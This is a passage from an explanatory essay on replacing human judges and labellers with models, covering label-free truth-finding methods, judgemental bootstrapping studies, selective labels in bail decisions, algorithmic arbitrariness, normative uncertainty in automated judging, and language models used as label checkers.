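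The blog posts come closest to questions that people can't label. Five people were right about 60% of the test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The model reached almost 80% without labels, so it can't have been predicting those people's answers. The researchers could measure accuracy only because the bloggers had stated their gender. The task also suits the method unusually well, since the model had learned the relevant pattern before the search began. Prompting the model with human labels gave poorer results, but those labels were only 53.8% accurate, which is nearly random, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would pick up people's systematic mistakes.

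ICM can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model, so it can't discover what a particular person wants without being told. In one test, the "better" poem in each pair was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun isn't part of the idea of a good poem.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a theoretical paper from 2026, offers an explanation of why coherent labels tend to be accurate. It treats coherence as a measure of simplicity, defined relative to the pretrained model. If the model can predict each of 100 labels from the earlier ones with a probability of 0.9, the whole set takes about 15 bits to describe. At a probability of 0.6, it takes about 74 bits. A preference for short descriptions stops a learner from fitting accidental patterns in a few labelled examples. However, a pretrained model has learned what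 is simple mostly from human writing, so a mistake that people make consistently may also have a short description.

Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies and train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic. On average, another Anthropic reward model scored it as highly as an assistant trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for maths and code. These scores show that the method can replace human labels in ordinary training, but they don't show whether the assistant is truthful about things its developers can't check.

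### Harder tests in 2026

Standard benchmarks may make these methods look more reliable than they are. Canavan and colleagues built datasets with three difficulties they expect in real use, and used them to test easy-to-hard training and label-free methods on Llama 3.1 models.

The first difficulty is that another feature may be more prominent than truth. In one dataset, each maths problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt included a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The character's opinion should not affect a method for finding truth. In other versions, one solution had extra punctuation or an unusual tense. Performance fell for the most salient of these features. When public statements could be sorted by factual accuracy or by political leaning, most methods sorted them by political leaning, even when prompted for accuracy.

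One of the tested methods, contrast-consistent search, shows how this can happen. It looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that gives confident and opposite scores to a statement and its denial. Truth has this property, but so does "what the character believes", because someone who believes a statement rejects its denial. The method's training objective doesn't distinguish between them. This is again the choice between the intended and instrumental policies, although here no human label has pushed the model towards the human answer.

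The second difficulty is imbalanced data. A developer who wants to detect malicious computer commands will mostly have harmless examples, and won't know how many malicious ones are mixed in. The researchers used training sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the command sequences were safe. In a set of 1,000 sequences where 99% are safe, a model that calls every sequence safe is right 990 times but misses all ten dangerous ones. If all the training examples are safe, the most obvious difference between them can't be the difference between safe and dangerous that the developer wants the model to learn.

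The third dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions. A good method should be confident about the maths and give intermediate scores to the opinions, which have no objectively right answer. The opinions are the only undecidable items in this group of experiments, and they are easy to tell apart from the maths solutions. A harder test would mix clear and borderline examples of the same kind.

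No method did reliably well on any of the three difficulties. Combining several predictors, or adding easy labelled questions to a method that otherwise uses no labels, sometimes helped but didn't solve the problem. The paper didn't test ICM directly. It tested a related method that takes less compute and that an earlier study had found to produce labels of similar accuracy, so the results are strong but indirect evidence about ICM.

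A probe trained without labels separates statements into two groups, but doesn't identify which group is true. Canavan and colleagues, like earlier researchers, treated as true whichever group gave the better result on labelled data. This made the tests easier than real use, because a developer with questions that nobody can answer would have no such labels. The developer could use some easy questions to decide which group is true, but would then have to assume that the same choice is right for the hard ones.

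## What changes when a classifier replaces human judges?

For some decisions, a model that only predicts what a person would say does better than that person. People who sort patients, borrowers or students often follow a sensible rule but apply it inconsistently. A model of their decisions can apply the same rule much more consistently.

The psychologist Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, explained how to build a model that replaces an expert judge. The expert rates many cases, each described by the same set of numbers, such as test scores. A linear regression then finds the weights on those numbers that best reproduce the expert's ratings, and the weighted sum is used in place of new ratings. Psychologists call this judgemental bootstrapping. The method doesn't require records of what later happened to the patients or students being rated.

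Suppose an admissions officer's rule correlates at 0.5 with students' later results, and the officer's actual ratings correlate at 0.8 with the rule. If the departures from the rule are random, the ratings will correlate with the results at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. A model that applies the rule every time will correlate with them at 0.50. The model therefore explains 25% of the variation in results, while the officer's ratings explain 16%.

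The officer's departures may not be random, though. An officer who goes against the rule for a good reason has knowledge that the model lacks. Goldberg used an equation that allows for this:

r(judge) = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

r(model) = G × Rₑ

Rₑ measures how well the best linear rule predicts the outcome, and Rₛ measures how well a linear rule predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between the two rules' predictions. C is the correlation between the parts of the outcome and the ratings that the rules leave unexplained, so it is high when the judge's departures from the linear rule tend to be in the right direction. In the example, G × Rₑ is 0.5, Rₛ is 0.8 and C is zero. If Rₑ were 0.6, the officer would predict the outcome as well as the model once C reached about 0.21.

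### Twenty-nine clinicians and their models

Goldberg tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read 861 psychiatric patients' results on a personality questionnaire, with 11 scores per patient, and had rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the patients' diagnoses, and the typical model's had a correlation of 0.31. For 25 of the 29 clinicians, the model was more accurate than the person.

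The models mostly kept their advantage on new cases. When Goldberg built each model from a seventh of the profiles and compared it with its clinician on the rest, the model outperformed the clinician 79% of the time. When he used only a tenth of the profiles, the figure was 72%.

The equation shows why the gain was only 0.03. If the typical clinician's departures from the linear rule had been pure noise, the correlation would have been about 0.24. The other 0.04 or so came from real information in those departures. The model left out both the information and the noise, and it did better because there was more noise. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a later reanalysis of the same ratings, found that rules which also used the spread of a patient's scores fitted the clinicians' judgements better than the linear rule did.

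Averaging several people's judgements also removes noise. The mean rating of all 29 clinicians had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, which was higher than the typical model's and higher than the 0.33 for a model of that mean. Bootstrapping is therefore most useful when a second opinion is too expensive. Neither method removes a shared mistake. If all the clinicians give too much weight to one score, both the average and the model will too.

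Every patient in the study had been diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. The result therefore applies only to inconsistency on cases with a known answer, not to patients whom a careful psychiatrist could not have placed in either group.

### How much of the judge is in the model?

The usual explanation for these results is that the model distils the expert's wisdom. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports a test of that explanation. If the expert's weights matter, a model that uses them should do better than one with random weights. Dawes and a colleague generated 10,000 random sets of weights for each of five tasks, and kept only the direction of each factor fixed, so that better exam scores always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tried weighting every factor equally. The table gives the correlation with the true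 outcome:

| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, predicted by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, predicted by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students by staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of shapes, set by a hidden formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

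The models of judges beat the judges in every row, but random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better than both. Linear rules often give similar answers even when their weights differ a lot. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. The expert mainly contributes by knowing which factors to look at and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but the features they recorded did when combined in a regression.

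Dawes knew of one published exception. Forty-three bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and were right about 74% of them on average, against 72% for their models. Goldberg later rescaled the financial ratios, several of which had very uneven distributions, and found that 72% of the models then beat their loan officers. A developer who skips that kind of step may blame the method for a badly prepared input. (The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, was right about 80% of the firms.)

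Later reviews also support the method, though their findings are less dramatic. Armstrong's *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2001) reviewed many studies and concluded that the models' predictions are similar to the experts'. It also cited three studies in which companies made better production decisions with such models. Kaufmann and Wittmann's 2016 meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found that the models did better than people on average, and that the gain was larger where the outcome was objective.

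The comparison is fairest to the model when it and the human judge have the same numbers. Dawes could find no study in which clinical judgement beat a statistical rule under that condition, but people in real jobs often have more information. In the admissions example, the officer's ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with the rule. If half of the remaining variance in the ratings comes from interviews, which are unrelated to the test scores and have a correlation of 0.4 with later results, the officer's ratings have a correlation of about 0.57 with those results. The model has no interview data, so its correlation stays at 0.50. A regression on test scores cannot distinguish the officer's good use of an interview from the effect of a bad mood.

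### Outcomes that exist only for some people

Comparing people with models requires known outcomes, and the decisions of the people being compared often determine which outcomes are known. The graduate students in Dawes's table had all been admitted, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. If a committee admits only applicants it rates highly, the ratings of those who get in will be similar. Those ratings may then predict very little about which students do better, even if they were excellent at keeping out people who would have failed. The committee's figure of 0.19 also came from only 23 of the 111 students, because the rating scale had changed from year to year.

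A decision can also help cause the outcome that seems to confirm it. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a table to tip badly, serves it carelessly and gets a small tip.

Researchers call the missing outcomes the selective labels problem, and bail is the standard example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and only those at home can miss their court date. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge jails 40 who behave erratically at the hearing and releases 60, of whom 12 miss their court date. A model trained on the files will estimate the risk at 12/60 = 20% for all 100. If half of the jailed defendants would also have missed their date, the true figure is (12 + 20)/100 = 32%. As with the chest scans that radiologists couldn't decide, the labels are not missing at random.

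Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, proposed a comparison that avoids guessing what jailed defendants would have done. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. The method, called contraction, takes the defendants whom a lenient judge released and has the model jail more of them, starting with those it ranks as riskiest, until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. Every outcome it then counts is a real one. With invented figures per 100 defendants:

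| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 70 | 12 |
| Lenient judge's releases, less the 20 the model ranks riskiest | 70 | 9 |

The model does better than the strict judge here, with the same number of people in jail and three fewer missed court dates. But contraction can only add to the people a lenient judge jailed, so it can't test whether the model would have been right to release any of those ten. It also fails if the courts send harder cases to particular judges.

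*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied these ideas to arrests in New York City. Judges had released almost half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court. In one simulation, releasing defendants by the model's ranking cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. The simulation estimated outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records, so its results depend on more assumptions than a contraction's do.

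The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions, and it too would have done better than the judges, which is another example of bootstrapping. The result suggests that information judges get in the courtroom but not from the file, such as a defendant's manner, misleads them more often than it helps them.

The main objection is that judges may not be trying to predict missed court dates. A judge who releases a risky defendant because she is the only carer for two children hasn't made a forecasting error. Kleinberg and colleagues recognised this, and argued that New York law at the time required judges to consider only the risk of non-appearance. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, allowed for judges having private information and aims of their own, and estimated from the New York data that at least 20% of the judges made systematic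 prediction errors. This is good evidence that some judges can be improved on, but far from enough to show that a model should replace all of them.

### When one coin toss decides for everyone

All of these comparisons count a judge's inconsistency as a defect, which is right when a case has a correct answer. When there is no correct answer, or nobody can find it, inconsistency keeps similar cases from all getting the same arbitrary decision.

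Imagine a job applicant whom no reviewer could justifiably accept or reject. The applicant applies to ten firms, and at each one the reviewer in effect tosses a coin. All ten reject with a probability of 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024. If the ten firms buy the same classifier, there is only one toss, which happened when the developer trained it:

| Who decides | Rejected by all ten | Accepted by all ten | Average number of rejections |
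|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent reviewers | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | 5 |
| Two independent classifiers, five firms each | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 5 |
| One classifier | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 5 |

The average is the same in every row, so an audit of any one firm would find nothing unusual. But ten independent reviewers would leave about one of 1,024 such applicants with no acceptances, while the shared classifier would leave about 512 with none if its decision on each applicant were a separate coin toss. Reapplying with the same form wouldn't help, because the classifier would make the same decision.

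If people's labels for a certain kind of applicant divide evenly, a trained classifier's estimate will fall close to 0.5, and accidents of training, rather than a random choice in each case, will determine which side of the threshold it lands on. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez et al., 2024) demonstrated this effect in models that detect toxic comments. It compared models that were about equally accurate overall and differed only in minor choices, such as the random numbers used to start training. The models classified some of the same comments differently, and these disagreements affected some social groups more than others. A website that chooses one of these models therefore also chooses, without knowing it, which people to silence.

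Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision usually does not wrong anyone merely by being arbitrary. A private employer who picks one decent applicant over another on a whim may choose badly, but the rejected applicant ordinarily has no claim to a better reason and can apply elsewhere. Creel and Hellman are concerned about cases where many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, because a rejected applicant can then lose access to a wide range of opportunities. A loss that large needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule can't provide one.

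On this view, firms may all reject the same applicant if they have a good reason, as haulage firms do when a driver has no licence. Making the algorithm consistent would not be enough, since it is already perfectly consistent. Creel and Hellman propose restoring some randomness. If each firm makes its own random choice among the applicants whom the classifier can't separate, an applicant's chance of ten rejections returns to 1 in 1,024. When applicants are truly tied, this doesn't reduce accuracy, because the classifier had no grounds for choosing between them.

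Randomising is less attractive outside the hiring market. A person has only one benefits office and one bail hearing, so there is nothing to spread the risk across, and most people would be appalled to learn that a court had used a lottery. An appeal to someone with more information is better in those settings. Randomising is also wrong for decidable cases that a classifier gets wrong, because ten firms could correct one error instead of each making it some of the time. The arguments for and against replacing people with a model therefore apply to different inputs, and a developer who dropped the undecided cases from the training data can't tell which argument applies to a given input.

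### "Just pick a rule"

Some cases stay undecided even when everyone knows all the facts. A moderator may understand exactly what a comment means and who will read it, and still not know whether the site ought to protect cruel jokes about politicians. Philosophers call this normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, a law review article named after the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's ideal judge, Cox (2026) argues that it is irrational to settle such cases the practical way, by choosing the most plausible rule and writing it into the system so that decisions are at least consistent.

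Cox imagines an automated judge whose designers are unsure which of two theories of judging is right. In one case, the theory they favour, which they think is 51% likely to be right, allows a ruling for either side, while the other allows only a ruling for the plaintiff. A machine that follows the favoured theory might rule for the defendant, with a 49% risk of error. That risk is unnecessary, because a ruling for the plaintiff would be correct under both theories.

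The stakes can also differ. Say the designers are 90% sure of a theory on which a ruling for the plaintiff is a minor mistake, and give 10% to a theory on which a ruling for the defendant is a disaster. If the minor mistake costs 1 and the disaster costs 20, the expected costs are

plaintiff: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

defendant: 0.1 × 20 = 2

and the machine should rule for the plaintiff, against the theory its designers think is almost certainly right. The conclusion holds whenever the disaster is more than nine times as bad as the mistake. This has the same form as Chow's rule with unequal penalties, but the penalties are much harder to obtain. Cox points out that two theories may not measure mistakes on the same scale, and that some theories may have no scale at all. She doesn't claim to have a general solution.

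Cox raises a question of timing, which she calls the scope of choice: whether to settle many cases in advance, like following a diet, or decide each one as it comes, like ordering a meal. A conventional classifier commits its developers to one answer for thousands of future cases, including cases with features nobody thought of, whereas a human judge can wait until a case arises. Cox thinks a broad choice suits self-driving cars, because there is no time to deliberate during a crash and human drivers also rely on rules of thumb. Courts exist partly to confront hard cases, which favours deciding fewer of them at once.

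Cox qualifies her defence of human judges. People often object that a machine can't give its real reasons, and she argues that a good human judge often doesn't either. In the last example, a judge who rules for the plaintiff does so because of the stakes, while privately believing that the defendant probably has the better case. The judge is unlikely to admit this in the written opinion.

Cox's argument is weakest where it compares people with machines. She suggests that wise judges take their uncertainty into account, but presents this as an instinct and does not measure how often real judges do it. Tired moderators with a long rule book may "just pick" as readily as any program. She also considers models trained to predict human decisions, which might learn some of the caution of the people they copy. She doubts that they would do so in a principled way and sees a serious risk of distortion.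 For example, a model could learn that judges usually favour plaintiffs in a certain kind of case without representing the stakes that made them do it, and would then rule the same way when the stakes were low.

Cox is more hopeful about systems that remain uncertain about their objective and ask people questions. A language model could also help a judge find cases where two of the judge's own principles conflict. A person still makes the decision in both uses.

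### Where machines have taken over

There is reason to doubt reports of fully automated judges. A 2019 magazine story about an Estonian "robot judge" still circulates, although Estonia's justice ministry has said that the project never existed. Chinese courts reportedly have a system that produces rulings. The documented uses in the United States are more limited. In *Ross v. United States*, a 2025 case in the District of Columbia's appeals court, one judge used ChatGPT to check his intuition about what counts as common knowledge, and a colleague stressed that the judge had not delegated the decision.

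Public agencies have gone further in automating less prominent decisions. Cox recounts the case of Tammy Dobbs, whose medical assistance was wrongly cut in half because an algorithm ignored one of her health conditions. The mistake was uncovered only through a lawsuit. Catherine Taylor lost federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her file, and the error was corrected only because one official chose to look into it. Anyone with the file could have decided either case correctly in a few minutes, which is a reason to keep a way for people to reach a human, even where a model is more accurate on average.

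Social media companies have been the fastest to replace human judges with classifiers. In August 2025 TikTok announced a reorganisation that put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk, and said that automated systems already removed more than 85% of the posts it took down for breaking its rules. That figure doesn't measure how many removals were mistaken or how many posts that broke the rules stayed up. If nobody checks the posts the classifier leaves up, TikTok also has a selective labels problem.

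Some replacements are temporary or partial. Dawes describes a hospital that adopted a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis, then dropped it because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who had done better. The staff could see the formula's mistakes but perhaps not their own. By 1979 he knew of at least four American universities that used a linear model to select students, but they used it only for a first screening, and people chose among the applicants who passed.

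### Language models as checkers of labels

Developers also use models to replace the people who check labels. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested how well this works for a kind of grammar test. Each item pairs a sentence the test writers consider acceptable with one they consider unacceptable, and a language model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Native speakers sometimes disagree with the test writers' judgments, so careful test writers have several people check each pair.

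Tang and Qu used 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, each judged by 12. They called a label unsupported if no more than half of the judges chose the authors' sentence, which happened for 19 English and 112 French pairs. Three language models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna) then did the checking in place of people. They either chose the better sentence or rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5. On the English pairs:

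| Checker | Agreement with the majority of other judges | Share of unsupported labels caught |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% |
| Majority of five people | 93% | 44% |
| Language models choosing a sentence | 94–95% | 9–20% |
| Language models rating each sentence | 81–90% | 38–52% |

The models that chose between sentences agreed with the human majority more often than a panel of five people did, but they missed at least four out of five of the labels that people rejected. High agreement is easy to achieve here, because a checker that approved every label would agree with people on about 95% of the pairs while catching no unsupported labels. Rating the sentences separately caught more unsupported labels but also raised many false alarms.

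With only 19 unsupported English labels, the estimates are rough. The best model scored below a panel of three people on a measure combining catches and false alarms, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero. An unsupported label isn't necessarily wrong. For one pair, "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", the judges divided evenly, and none of the seven model-based checks flagged it. Because the judges had to choose, the split may reflect disagreement or two acceptable answers.

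Tang and Qu worry more about the effect on test scores. They gave the pairs to ten smaller open models and looked only at pairs whose labels people supported. The models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on pairs that the main checker, Gemini's ratings, had flagged than on those it had accepted. A developer who deletes flagged pairs therefore deletes items that people find clear but language models more often get wrong. Removing them raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs left it unchanged. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so the deletion mainly distorts their absolute scores.

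In one French pair, 92% of the judges preferred the authors' word for a painter's materials. All seven checks flagged the pair, and only two of the ten open models preferred the authors' sentence. Tang and Qu suspect that the checkers and the models under test have similar preferences because they learned from similar text, but they didn't test this.

Human checkers also tend to flag pairs that language models find hard. The gap was 13.7 points for pairs flagged by one person and 21.7 for pairs flagged by a majority of three. On this measure, Gemini's ratings were clearly worse than one person and about level with a majority of three. The models that chose between sentences produced gaps of around 30 points. A replication on Dutch sentences, with the whole procedure fixed in advance, found a gap of 13.4 points for Gemini's ratings, but the difference from a single human checker was mostly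 too small to be sure of. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to people instead of deleting them, which keeps most of the savings.

### When outputs become labels

Tang and Qu studied tests, but model outputs also end up in training data. Some developers add them deliberately, while others may not know they are there. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of the crowd workers they hired to summarise texts had used a language model to do it. A model can also influence the labels people choose, since people often follow a suggestion when an item is ambiguous.

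For undecidable items, this can turn a tie into an apparent consensus. Suppose a website has 1,000 human labels for a certain kind of borderline comment, and 510 of them are "toxic". A classifier learns a probability of 0.51 and, because it has to choose, marks the next 1,000 such comments "toxic". If the developer adds those decisions to the training data each time, the share of "toxic" labels changes as follows:

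| Training data | "Toxic" labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 510 of 1,000 | 51% |
| After one round of automatic labels | 1,510 of 2,000 | 75.5% |
| After two rounds | 2,510 of 3,000 | 83.7% |
| After nine rounds | 9,510 of 10,000 | 95.1% |

The classifier's predictions for these comments now look almost certain, although nobody has learned anything new about them. Under Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 0.2, the original classifier would have abstained on all of them, while the one trained after two rounds would answer. Storing the probability of 0.51 instead of the verdict would have kept the share at 51%.

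When the labels are outcomes, a classifier can also prevent the collection of evidence that would correct it, as can a system that stops deferring too early. For example, a bail model might recommend jail whenever it estimates the risk of a missed court date at above 25%. Suppose the true rate for a certain kind of defendant is 20%, but four of the first ten happen to miss their court date. The model then estimates their risk at 40%, the court releases no more of them, and the estimate never changes. A moderation team can prevent this with random checks by people who don't see the classifier's verdict. A court can't release defendants at random to improve a dataset, so it needs some judges who disagree with the model and are free to overrule it.
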